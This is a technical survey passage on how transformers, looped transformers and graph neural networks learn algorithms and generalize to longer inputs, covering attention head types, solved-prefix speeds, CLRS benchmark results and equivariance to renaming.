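In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to count back, so the answer to "k t m r 3" is t. In the letter task, the second letter of the last token identifies the earlier token to find, so the answer to "k4 t7 m2 r5 xt" is t7. The full tasks chained up to four such steps.

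For each task, they trained a 12-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a rotary position encoding. To classify the heads, they swapped tokens in the input. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, so its attention is invariant to the swap. A symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens, so it is equivariant. The number task required positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to pass on the result, whereas the letter task required only symbolic heads. In both tasks, accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly one type or the other.

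The researchers also constructed a head of each type by hand, using a single rotary angle θ. For a token d places back, when the number asks for k places, the positional head's score is

cos((d − k)θ).

This score is highest at d = k, but it is nearly as high whenever the extra distance, d − k, amounts to nearly a whole number of turns. With θ = 0.8 radians, 55 places are almost exactly seven turns, so a token 58 places back scores almost as high as the correct one 3 places back. In general, the correct token's score can exceed the next highest by at most 2π²/n² for an input of n tokens, which is 0.07 at 17 tokens and 0.00003 at 850.

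The symbolic head places the letters at equal intervals on a circle, so eight letters are 45 degrees apart. Without a positional encoding, the correct letter scores 1 − cos 45° = 0.29 higher than its neighbours, however long the input is. A rotary encoding adds a rotation that grows with distance and can reduce this difference, but the effect is small when the angle is small.

This theory predicts that the letter model will handle longer inputs better. Urrutia and colleagues tested this by adding unneeded tokens to the start of the input. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850, or 53 times the training length, while the number model barely generalized. But the theory does not predict the exact length at which the model fails. For an angle typical of one layer of the letter model, the theory's limit on the lead falls to zero at about 290 tokens, well before the trained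 model failed.

Since each mechanism had its own task, the experiment can't separate the mechanism's effect from other differences between the tasks. Larger models show a similar contrast on one-step versions. When input length increased from 12 to 100, GPT 5.4's accuracy without written reasoning fell from 98% to 8% on number tasks, but only from 96% to 85% on letter tasks. The researchers included only language models that did well on short letter tasks, which somewhat favours this result.

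### Two ways to track rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found two mechanisms that can each solve the task they studied. Their models read 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and gave the resulting order after each one. The researchers mostly fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million weights, but also trained GPT-2 models and models of other sizes.

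Some models combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For four rearrangements a, b, c and d, they compute ab and cd in one layer and (ab)(cd) in the next. This associative algorithm needs about seven steps for 100 rearrangements, because each step doubles the number covered.

Other models first compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This parity rules out half of the orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. The models then use an associative procedure to choose among the rest. In their early layers, some heads attend mostly to rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps, and a simple probe can read the parity long before it can read the final order. Activation patching also supported dividing the models into these two types. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model follows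 it exactly.

Both types of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity models still got the parity right at some lengths where they no longer got the order right. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 models trained on sequences of up to 25 rearrangements, only those learning the associative algorithm could handle 50.

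The order of the training examples alone could change which algorithm a model learned. Model size had little effect, but earlier training mattered more. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity algorithm if they had not. First training the models to predict parity pushed even the pretrained ones towards the parity algorithm.

The task's group structure can also affect generalization when a model writes out each intermediate state. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers that do this can generalize to much longer problems when the group is cyclic, as with shifts of the days of the week, but generalize poorly when it contains every rearrangement of a set of items.

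With three objects, the parity models represented the six possible orders as the corners of a triangular prism. Parity determined which triangular end an order was on, and the remaining information determined which corner of that triangle. The associative models' representations were less tidy, and in some of these models a linear probe couldn't read parity from any layer. The parity models therefore had the more readable representation but generalized less well. The parity rule is exact at every length, so their weakness probably lies in how they compute the remaining information, which Li and colleagues suspect depends on heuristics or memorization.

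## Sharing weights across layers

If h(t) is the state of a looped transformer after t runs of its shared block (one vector for each token) and e is the embedded input, each loop computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e),

and the network reads its answer from the state after the last loop. Some versions feed in e only at the start. A block of two layers that runs 16 times is 32 layers deep but has only two layers' worth of weights. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this strict sharing from relaxed versions, which add some weights specific to each loop.

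An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a looped one can run for longer when an input needs more steps. Researchers hope that one loop will learn to carry out one step of an algorithm. The network could then handle a longer input by running more loops, and a person could understand it by understanding a single step. But weight sharing ensures only that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The state that enters loop 9 usually differs from the one that entered loop 3, so the two loops may do different computations.

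### One loop for each symbol

A looped transformer could compute the parity of n bits one bit at a time. In each loop, the input bits shift one place to the right, and the running answer flips if the bit that arrives is a 1. After n loops, all n bits have been counted. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote out solutions of this kind for parity, copying and binary addition in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, then tested whether training could find something similar.

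Their networks had no positional encoding and were trained only on final answers, with n loops for an input of length n. The same block therefore had to produce the answer after 11 loops for an 11-bit string and after 12 for a 12-bit string, which should favour a step that works at any point in the sequence. After training on up to 20 bits, the networks computed parity almost perfectly beyond 40 bits. They also copied and added almost perfectly on inputs ten digits longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers failed. Networks that always ran 20 loops beat ordinary ones on some tasks but did worse than those that ran n loops. They also wrote their answers one token at a time, so the number of loops may not be the only reason for the difference.

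Fan and colleagues had to know how many steps each training example needed, and the number of steps is part of the algorithm. Their results are also about accuracy, so they don't show what each loop computes.

### A solved prefix that grows at a fixed speed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, examined what the network computes in each loop, using running products in a group as the task. The input is a list of group elements, and the correct output at position i is the product of the first i. The groups were addition modulo 60, the 24 rearrangements of four items (S₄), the 120 rearrangements of five items (S₅), and the 60 of these that take an even number of swaps (A₅). Since every position has its own correct answer, the researchers could decode the state after each loop and see how far the network had got.

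In the S₄ and A₅ networks that learned the task, the solved part of the list started at the left and grew by a constant number of positions per loop. This speed was roughly the same for short and long lists. It depended on how many loops the network had in training, as these results for small S₄ networks show:

| Loops in training for a list of n elements | Speed needed to finish | Median measured speed |
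|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 positions per loop | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

So the speed was roughly the training length divided by the number of training loops. Across 23 networks and eight such ratios, the measured speed grew as the ratio to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where 1 would be exact proportionality. Networks with 2n loops took two loops per element, although others did the same step in one.

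The rule has limits. Parity networks never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had, perhaps because combining a few bits at once requires nothing extra. A₅ networks that needed to cover 4 positions per loop reached only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues present the rule as an observed regularity, since they did not show that faster solutions would have been equally easy to learn.

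### Serial steps instead of a parallel scan

The parallel scan, the pairwise associative algorithm that Li and colleagues found in some ordinary transformers, is faster and needs only five rounds for 32 elements. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their looped networks eight loops for 32 elements, three more than a scan needs. These networks still worked from left to right, at about two positions per loop, and ran out of loops before the end of the list. Adding learned position labels, which could help a scan pair the right elements, made no difference.

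They conclude that weight sharing changes which algorithm a network learns. However, they rely on *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* for how ordinary transformers behave, and did not look for scans in their own networks without weight sharing. Their direct comparison measured only accuracy, using 12-layer networks that differed in how many layers had their own weights.

With the same number of parameters, networks scored 15% on S₄ lists of 64 elements when their layers shared no weights, 21% when they shared all of them, and up to 28% when they shared some. On A₅, networks with three or more separate sets of weights didn't learn the task. When the layers instead had the same width, so that less sharing meant more parameters, the unshared networks did slightly better than the fully shared ones on both groups. Some sharing therefore seems to help when parameters are scarce. The evidence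 that sharing replaces a parallel algorithm with a serial one comes from comparing different studies.

Training was also unreliable. Only 8 of 22 A₅ networks learned to chain products, and the others never got past the second position. The networks that did learn were easy to adapt. In all four attempts, training one further with fewer loops doubled its speed from 1 to 2, and it kept the same method.

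No S₅ network learned the task under the standard curriculum, which starts with short lists. The probable cause is the size of the multiplication table, since S₅ has 14,400 pairs and A₅ has 3,600. When the researchers first trained networks on single pairs for much longer, all ten S₅ networks succeeded. Circuit depth can't explain the original failure, because in theory A₅ and S₅ are equally hard for circuits of limited depth.

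On a public benchmark of running parity, two of four networks trained on 32-bit lists got at least 96% of 128-bit lists completely right. None of the four got any 256-bit lists completely right. An earlier looped convolutional network could solve 512-bit lists. Its filters use only nearby positions, which Zhang and colleagues think protects it from interference by the rest of a long input.

### Too few loops and too many

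If a network's speed is constant, the number of loops it needs should be proportional to the length of the list. The S₄ networks with a speed of about 2 elements per loop should therefore finish 32 elements in 16 loops, although they trained with only about eight. They got 69% of positions right with eight loops and 97% with 16. The extra loops completed the positions at the end of the list, with no change to the weights or the input.

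Running the same networks for more loops reduced their accuracy to 85% after 32 loops and 78% after 48. Networks trained on addition modulo 60 fell from 75% after eight loops to 5% after 48. Networks trained with more loops were generally more stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v loops, where v is the speed measured at the training lengths. In their tests, this came close to the best possible choice.

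*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the decline. Each input described a small machine that changes state with each symbol it reads, then listed up to 32 symbols. Networks trained to give the last answer after one loop per symbol were always right at loop 32, but they were right 61% of the time one loop later and 22% of the time at loop 64.

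The computation itself was sound. Position k got its answer at loop k, and the rest of the run depended on that answer. The researchers copied the vector at position 8 and loop 8 from a run on one input into a run on another. In all 237 usable pairs, and in each of ten networks, every later answer then matched what the machine would give from the transplanted state.

But training had never required the networks to keep an answer. When the loss was applied to one randomly chosen position, still at the final loop, 99.8% of the last answers remained at loop 64. An answer computed at loop 5 now had to be readable at loop 32, so the networks learned to keep it. After an answer appeared, its position needed more loops before later positions could rely on the stored state. Freezing each position as soon as its answer appeared cut accuracy to 4%, but freezing it four loops later did not lower accuracy.

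### Measuring before the state settles

A natural way to test whether a loop does a distinct step is to skip it, or to compare what successive loops do. Zhang and colleagues show why such tests can mislead. Suppose the state reaches a fixed point h*, where

F(h*, e) = h*.

Once the network reaches the fixed point h*, skipping a loop changes nothing, and any two loops look identical because they start from the same state. This is true whether the network reached h* in 20 gradual steps or by a shortcut in the first two loops.

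To see how much this matters, they trained 64 networks on two simple bit tasks until all were perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Among the 50 networks with enough correct answers to test, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. Similarity between loops was only weakly correlated with accuracy on longer inputs, with rank correlations of at most 0.32.

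Their alternative is the convergence time τ(n, i), the first loop at which the decoded answer at position i of an n-element input reaches its final value and stays there. At a speed of 2, for example, position 20 settles at loop 10. How the longest convergence time grows with n indicates the type of algorithm:

- If it stays constant, the network uses a shortcut.
- If it grows with the logarithm of n, the network uses a parallel scan.
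- If it grows in proportion to n, the network works serially.

As a check, the researchers built networks that had access to the i-th token only from loop i onwards and so had to work serially. As expected, these networks took exactly one more loop to converge for each additional token.

The measure shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the network computed it, so the researchers also replaced the state at single positions during a run. The damage spread only to later positions that the network had not yet solved. The boundary between safe and vulnerable positions moved at the measured speed, so the solved prefix is part of the computation and not just an effect of decoding.

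Measurements from early in the run also predicted which networks would handle longer inputs. In three sets of 16 networks that differed only in random seed, the share of a 32-element list solved within the training loops had a rank correlation of 0.83 (S₄), 0.90 (A₅) and 0.58 (parity) with accuracy at lengths 64 and 128. Part of this correlation is expected, because a network that can't finish at length 32 is unlikely to do better at 64. On A₅, where most networks either learned the method or failed completely, the similarity between successive loops was also predictive.

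### The same weights, different steps

A shared block can perform different operations in different loops, although the steady solved prefix might suggest that it always repeats one. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports this in networks that follow links through a graph. Each node had one outgoing link, and the network had to name the node eight links from the start. The networks had six or eight loops, and training supervised only the final answer.

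One eight-loop network moved mainly one node per loop on some inputs and mainly two on others. Once it reached the target, it stayed there even when the researchers ran more loops. So the same weights could advance it one node, two or none, depending on the state entering the loop.

To test whether the state really selects the operation, the researchers froze a six-loop network and trained a linear map J to adjust its state before one additional loop:

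h(t+1) = F(J(h(t))).

The map acted on each token separately, so it could not itself look up links in the graph. On new graphs, an extra loop without J ended one node past the target 48.2% of the time. A map trained for this step raised the figure to 99.6%, and another map trained to move two nodes succeeded 98.2% of the time.

The choice of step depended largely on attention. In three networks selected because they used both kinds of step, copying the attention patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run on the same input raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

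However, the one-node map was less reliable when applied repeatedly. Applying it before each of three consecutive loops gave the correct node only 56.3% of the time.

Training affected which step sizes the networks could take. Wu and colleagues also trained pairs of eight-loop networks from the same starting weights, one on final answers only and the other on every intermediate node as well. With a suitable map, the networks trained on intermediate nodes always managed a one-node step but managed a two-node step only 13.2% of the time. Those trained only on final answers managed them 66.5% and 50.5% of the time. Training on intermediate results may also explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues kept a steadier pace, since their training labels included every intermediate product.

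In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such labels to enforce one step per loop. They turned the middle layers of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B into a loop and trained loop k to give the contents of five boxes after k moves of objects between them. They rescaled the model's internal state after every loop to keep its size constant. After training on at most 32 moves, the model tracked all five boxes correctly in 95.5% of sequences of 512 moves, averaged over six runs.

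On a similar task, training on final answers alone extended the range at most eightfold, and removing the rescaling limited the extension to about twofold. A deeper model without weight sharing failed before reaching twice the training length. Weight sharing therefore contributed, but so did the intermediate labels and the rescaling. Results on larger models varied. A version with 7 billion parameters averaged 81% at 16 times the training length, although its best run was perfect.

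### Different algorithms, and correct answers without all the steps

Two looped transformers can both generalize to longer inputs but solve the task differently. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two published designs on chains of relations such as "the employer of the sister of". The first design keeps the current entity at the final token and attends to the next relation in each loop. The second stores each intermediate entity at the position of its relation, so the solved part moves along the chain. The designs differ in how they feed in the input, choose the number of loops and read out the answer, and the experiment doesn't show which of these causes them to solve the task differently.

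Both designs worked somewhat beyond their training length of 12 tokens and then failed, because the states they relied on deteriorated. On 30-token inputs, the first design got only 5.5% of the later steps right. Replacing the stored entity's state with one from a 20-token run raised this to 83.6%, so the block could still carry out the step when it received a good state. In the second design, the researchers could still decode one early entity in 96.9% of cases after several more loops, but the model could hardly apply the next relation to it.

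Liang and colleagues also found networks that generalized without representing every intermediate result. One of their tasks repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input and adds 1, modulo 50. If the next two inputs are 10 and 5, a starting number s becomes 10s + 1 and then

5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6,

which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. A network can skip everything before such a point and still be right. On this task, one network answered longer inputs correctly although its early intermediate values were hard to decode. Accuracy on long inputs is therefore poor evidence that one loop does one step.

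### Reusing an analysis from loop to loop

If the weights repeat, an interpretability tool made for one loop might work for the others. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this on two language models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers a variable number of times, set to 16 in this test.

A Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate state affects a later one, averaged over many prompts. Multiplying the intermediate state by this average derivative and decoding the result gives words that the state represents. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens gave only literal words such as "boots" in Ouro's first loop, but "Italy" in the second.

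On Huginn, lenses fitted separately for loops 8 and 12 were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when the researchers compared states equally far from the end of each loop. Researchers can therefore fit one lens and reuse it. Ouro's lenses were similar but not interchangeable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.885.

But each lens only works over a short range. On Huginn, it could read states no more than about two loops before its target. On Ouro, it could not carry a concept such as "Italy" across the boundary between two loops. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of every loop directly decodable as output, and the next loop rebuilds its internal representation. An analyst can reuse the method in each loop, but one reading doesn't cover the whole run.

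The fixed-point argument of Zhang and colleagues applies here too. Huginn's answers to easy questions were already readable by the second or third loop, so loops 8 and 12 may match closely partly because the state had nearly settled by then. Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between inputs, such as those that determined whether the graph networks moved one node or two.

### A model with 280 parameters

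Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a looped transformer whose operation in every loop is explicit. It evaluates Boolean expressions with full brackets, such as

((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)).

The first loop evaluates both inner brackets, which leaves (1 AND 1), and the second gives 1. In general, the number of loops equals the depth of nesting.

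To find the innermost brackets, the model gives each type of token a weight of +1, 0 or −1 and keeps a running total along the input. With +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for everything else, the total is the nesting depth. The model uses this total as its positional encoding and recomputes it in every loop. It then selects the deepest positions and processes each bracket there separately. Attention gathers the contents of the bracket at the position of its operator, an MLP replaces them with their value, and everything outside the selected brackets stays unchanged.

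The researchers trained this design from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Nine of ten runs produced an exact solution. These nine models answered every test expression correctly at depths 3 to 30. The test had 100 expressions per depth, with up to 7,441 tokens each. Larger versions did the same for arithmetic modulo 10 and for nested list operations such as maximum and median.

The exactness is possible because one loop turns an expression of depth 30 into an equivalent one of depth 29, using only operations on innermost brackets. Boolean logic has eight such operations if the order of the operands doesn't matter: three for AND, three for OR and two for NOT. If a model handles all eight and counts brackets correctly, a deeper expression requires no new kind of step.

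The parameters are easy to read as well. Seven are weights for the token types, 56 determine which tokens attention combines, and the other 217 belong to the MLP, which works as a table of the eight cases. Training recovered exactly the bracket weights that the researchers had chosen in a hand-built version. The attention parameters often differed from the hand-built ones but worked equally well.

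But the designers supplied most of the algorithm. They decided that the model would keep a running total, work on the deepest positions first, evaluate each bracket separately and stop when no brackets remained. They forced every token's state to be a discrete symbol after each loop and set the number of loops in training to the depth of the expression. The training targets also specified where the final value should appear and that all other positions should be blank at the end. The model still had to learn which tokens are brackets, which tokens to combine and what each operation returns.

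An ordinary looped transformer trained on the same expressions did much worse. With the correct number of loops and any of three common positional encodings, it was right on only 50% to 61% of Boolean expressions at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. But this network lacked the depth encoding, the discrete states and the separate treatment of brackets, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

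The design is also symmetric with respect to order. Attention adds up the contents of a bracket without recording their order, so the model treats "1 AND 0" and "0 AND 1" alike. This suits all the operations in the tests, but the model would give 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 the same answer. Ito and colleagues note that the model also needs explicit brackets and doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

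## Symmetry under reordering and renaming

Renumbering the towns on a road map does not change the map, so a route-finding algorithm should not depend on the numbering. Many tasks are also symmetric under renaming. For example, swapping x and y throughout a formula does not change its meaning. Graph networks build in symmetry under reordering, and researchers have tried several ways to build in symmetry under renaming.

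### One layer for one step of Bellman-Ford

In a graph network, each node v has a vector h(v), and one layer updates it to

h′(v) = φ(h(v), Σ ψ(h(v), h(u), w(u, v))), summed over the neighbours u of v,

where w(u, v) describes the link from u to v. The function ψ computes a message from each neighbour, and φ combines the total with the node's own vector. All nodes share the same ψ and φ, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs. Taking the smallest or largest message instead of the sum has the same effect.

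The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node, repeats a step of the same form, as *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) points out:

d(v) ← the smallest of d(v) and all the values d(u) + w(u, v).

Suppose no route to town C is known yet. Town A is 3 from the source and has a road of length 4 to C, and town B is 5 from the source and has a road of length 1 to C. The messages are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so C's distance becomes the smaller value, 6. A network that sums over neighbours can closely approximate this minimum. If ψ outputs e^(−70) and e^(−60), and φ takes the logarithm of their sum and divides it by −10, the result is 5.999995. The network only has to learn addition and an approximate minimum, because the architecture already supplies the loop over nodes and neighbours.

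In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) call this match algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network has n modules, such as ψ and φ, and would carry out the algorithm if each module computed the right function. If the hardest of these functions takes C examples to learn, the alignment is n · C, and a lower value means better alignment. A single MLP counts as one module, but it must learn the entire loop, so C is very large. Xu and colleagues proved that about n · C examples are enough when the modules are trained one at a time with correct intermediate results, but they relied on experiments for ordinary training.

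In one experiment, networks answered questions about a set of treasures. When asked for the difference between the highest and lowest value, an MLP was right 9% of the time. Deep Sets, a network that applies one function to every object and adds up the results, was right 96% of the time. The MLP reached 100% when the researchers first sorted the treasures by value, a form of canonization that leaves only a subtraction to learn. When asked which two treasures were furthest apart, Deep Sets scored 21% and graph networks over 90%. Both kinds of network ignore the order of the objects, so this symmetry can't explain the difference. The graph network did better because its function ψ can compare two objects at once.

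Graph networks also didn't need as many layers as the textbook algorithm has steps to be accurate. On a shortest-path task for which Bellman-Ford needs seven steps, networks with four layers scored 94% and those with seven scored 95%.

Under stricter conditions, a network has to learn the actual algorithm. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves this for networks that take the minimum over incoming messages and are trained on a few carefully chosen graphs with a penalty on nonzero weights. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) constructs a training set for K steps of Bellman-Ford from only K + 1 path-shaped graphs.

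*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-layer network in this way on graphs of up to six nodes, and the network stayed accurate on graphs of up to 200. Two layers can only find routes of up to two links, so the larger graphs did not test longer routes. The researchers applied a fast approximation to activation patching to a network with 18,240 connections and recovered the 10-parameter circuit that the theory predicts. This circuit emerged from a larger one long after the whole network had begun to generalize. When the same network also had to learn breadth-first search, it used the shortest distances as a shortcut instead of learning a separate search.

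### An aggregator that reads in order

CLRS-30 is a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding routes. Networks usually train on inputs of up to 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. The benchmark encodes even a list as a graph, with a position label on each node. Training can use hints, which are the intermediate states of the textbook algorithm.

Xu and Veličković (2024) deliberately dropped the symmetry in *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They replaced the aggregator in Triplet-GMPNN, a strong order-blind graph network, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes messages one by one in list order and updates a running state. Accuracy rose on eight of the ten tasks they classify as sequential, but the average over all 30 tasks fell.

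| Task | Order-blind | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Quickselect (find the value of a given rank) | 0.5% | 87.1% |
| Heapsort | 49.1% | 93.1% |
| Bubble sort | 80.5% | 95.8% |
| Maximum subarray | 76.4% | 83.5% |
| Binary search | 77.6% | 64.7% |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest distances) | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.7% | 25.1% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 80.0% | 75.8% |

For some tasks, the answer depends on the order of the inputs. The maximum subarray, for example, is the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4 the best sum is 4, but in 3, 4, −5 it is 7. An aggregator that ignores order has to recover it from the position labels, whereas an LSTM can keep a running best sum as it processes the list.

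This doesn't explain the gains on sorting, since a sorted list is the same whatever order the numbers arrived in. Order may matter for the hints instead, because bubble sort and heapsort compare and move items in a fixed sequence, which a network trained on hints has to reproduce. Two further tests by Xu and Veličković suggest that list order matters little to the sorted result. Removing the position labels raised the recurrent network's score on three of the four sorting tasks. When the LSTM read the nodes in random order, its accuracy on insertion sort was about the same as before (94.7% against 93.0%).

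Random order reduced accuracy from 99% to 6% on string matching and from 100% to 18% on depth-first search, whose textbook version uses the node numbers to decide which neighbour to visit first. But it raised accuracy from 25% to 85% on matrix chain order, where the order of the matrices also matters. The position labels still supplied that order, so the LSTM's fixed reading sequence seems to have hurt accuracy more than it helped. These experiments measured only accuracy and don't show what the recurrent network computes.

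### Current scores on CLRS

Networks that ignore node order have since outperformed the recurrent one by storing more relations. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes. It updates the pair (i, k) by attending over each possible intermediate node j and combining the vectors of (i, j) and (j, k), much as the route from i to k may pass through j. Renumbering the nodes still only renumbers the outputs. FloydNet averages 96.6%, with 100% on all four sorting tasks, 80% on Quickselect and 92% on matrix chain order.

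Training data also contributed to FloydNet's scores. When it was trained on the benchmark's fixed dataset instead of an unlimited supply of examples, it averaged 90.1%, and its score on one string-matching task fell from 99% to 27%. Hints helped on six tasks and hurt on many others.

The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.0% without hints. It also works on pairs, but it repeatedly runs a single block with 146,552 parameters, while FloydNet has tens of millions. One block trained on all 30 tasks together averaged 97.2%. Choosing a different version of the design for each task gave 98.0%, although Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. The choices registered beforehand gave 94.8%.

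These averages count individual answers, such as the route pointer of each node. If a network gets 97% of nodes right and its errors are independent, it gets 14% of 64-node graphs completely right. Real errors tend to cluster, but the gap between per-node and whole-graph accuracy can still be large. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes this gap for Bellman-Ford and for Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes. One older graph network, running breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs, labelled 98.5% of nodes correctly but got no graph completely right.

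Order-blindness also limits what a network can compute. A simple graph network whose nodes all start out alike can't tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has two neighbours in both. Pair vectors solve this case but not all others. FloydNet told apart only 270 of 400 pairs of different graphs in one test. Mohsenvand proved a similar limit for systems of equations such as "x + y + z is odd". For some solvable systems, any pair network without positions must give the same answers as it gives for unsolvable ones, whatever its weights, and the trained network did so. On two related problems where success is theoretically possible, the network trained on at most 32 variables made one mistake across all its tests with 500.

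### Learning from the answers alone

A network trained without hints can reach the right answers by its own method. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, recorded what networks trained on insertion sort would have answered after each step. The network trained without hints had almost all its final answers in place after the first few steps, so it worked on many items in parallel instead of placing one at a time, as insertion sort does.

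The network trained with hints updated its intermediate predictions more sequentially, as the textbook algorithm does. But its output barely tracked those predictions, and the researchers suggest it may treat the hints as a separate task. Reproducing an algorithm's steps is therefore weak evidence that a network uses them to find the answer.

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), the same researchers forced the network to use the hints. Each node can only be in one of a fixed set of states, and it receives exactly one message through attention. Numbers such as distances are kept separate from these states. They help determine which neighbour's message a node receives, but the network can only copy or add them. After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network solved six graph tasks perfectly on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

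A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, so there are finitely many cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all by hand, which guarantees correct answers on graphs of any size. This is strong evidence that the learned algorithm is general and its mechanism is readable, but the hints had specified the algorithm. Without the discrete states, accuracy was no better than that of older networks.

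Without hints, the discrete network never learned breadth-first search perfectly. The best versions learned a mechanism that was easy to interpret but not general. They used their k states to record each node's distance from the start, up to k links, and made errors beyond that distance.

Yu and colleagues found that FloydNet's layers resemble the intermediate steps of the textbook method for finding the maximum subarray, but they caution that this doesn't establish that the network carries out the method.

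### Replacing numbers without changing their order

Sorting also depends only on the relative order of the numbers, a symmetry that the small transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues lacked. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used the training loss to teach their no-hint network this symmetry. For each list, they generated another with the same relative order, and the loss favored similar representations of matching items at every step. Accuracy on sorting rose from 90.7% to 98.7%, higher than the recurrent network's score on any of the sorting tasks.

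One version of Mohsenvand's network enforces the symmetry exactly. It receives only comparisons between numbers, which record whether one is larger than the other and whether the two are equal. In a test of 41 trained networks, replacing the numbers changed none of 5.3 million answers. In a version that receives the numbers themselves, replacing them changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers on Bellman-Ford.

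The comparison network was right on every test input for nine of the 12 tasks whose answers depend only on comparisons. One of the nine was Quickselect, though for that task the network was trained on extra input sizes. On another task, finding the largest item in a set, it was trained on sets of at most 16 items and was at least 99.95% accurate on sets of 16,384.

When Mohsenvand trained the network to count with soft values between 0 and 1, it was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. With the same weights but exact counting, it was right on over 99.9%. The network had learned the right comparisons, but thousands of small errors in the soft count added up to wrong answers.

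The symmetry is also wrong for some tasks. Stretching one part of a coordinate axis keeps all points in the same order but can change whether two line segments cross. When tested on detecting these crossings, the comparison network stayed near chance, even with an extra input meant to supply the missing product of coordinates. The version that receives the numbers scored 99.3%.

### Renaming words

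SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a model has to translate into actions such as JUMP JUMP. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) explains that the "Add jump" split includes "jump" in training only as a command by itself, then tests it in longer phrases. A person who knows "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but ordinary networks often fail. The "Around right" split similarly withholds the combination "around right" from training.

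In 2020, Gordon and colleagues built the symmetry between such words into a network. Swapping "walk" and "jump" in the command swaps WALK and JUMP in the output, so a correct answer to "walk twice" guarantees a correct answer to "jump twice". The designer has to specify which words are interchangeable and which action belongs to each, so the architecture supplies part of the vocabulary. The network did well on both splits but failed on commands longer than those in training. Renaming can't help there because it doesn't change a command's length.

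In earlier equivariant models, one command could stand for only a constant number of others. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) enlarged these orbits, so that the number can grow exponentially. For example, if each verb could be changed separately among four options, a command with three verbs would stand for 4³ = 64 commands. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) extended the dataset to a group of eight renamings and reduced the computation needed to apply the symmetry to pretrained models.

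Adding training examples is another way to teach this. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes a method that finds recurring templates in the training data and fills them with other words, but it also cites mostly negative results for the method on a different task. All this work on SCAN is about accuracy. The symmetry guarantees that the network treats "jump" like "walk", but it doesn't show how the network handles "twice".

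### Renaming variables and people

Variable names in logical formulas carry no meaning. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024) gives the example of a formula that requires *a* now and *b* at the next step. The formula's solution is a sequence with *a* first and *b* second, and swapping the names in the formula swaps them in the solution. The paper's embeddings make a model robust to such renaming by construction.

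They also let the model accept more variables than it saw in training. A simpler method would rename the variables in order of appearance, as x₁, x₂ and so on. But if no training formula had more than two variables, x₃ would have an untrained vector, as would a position label beyond the training length.

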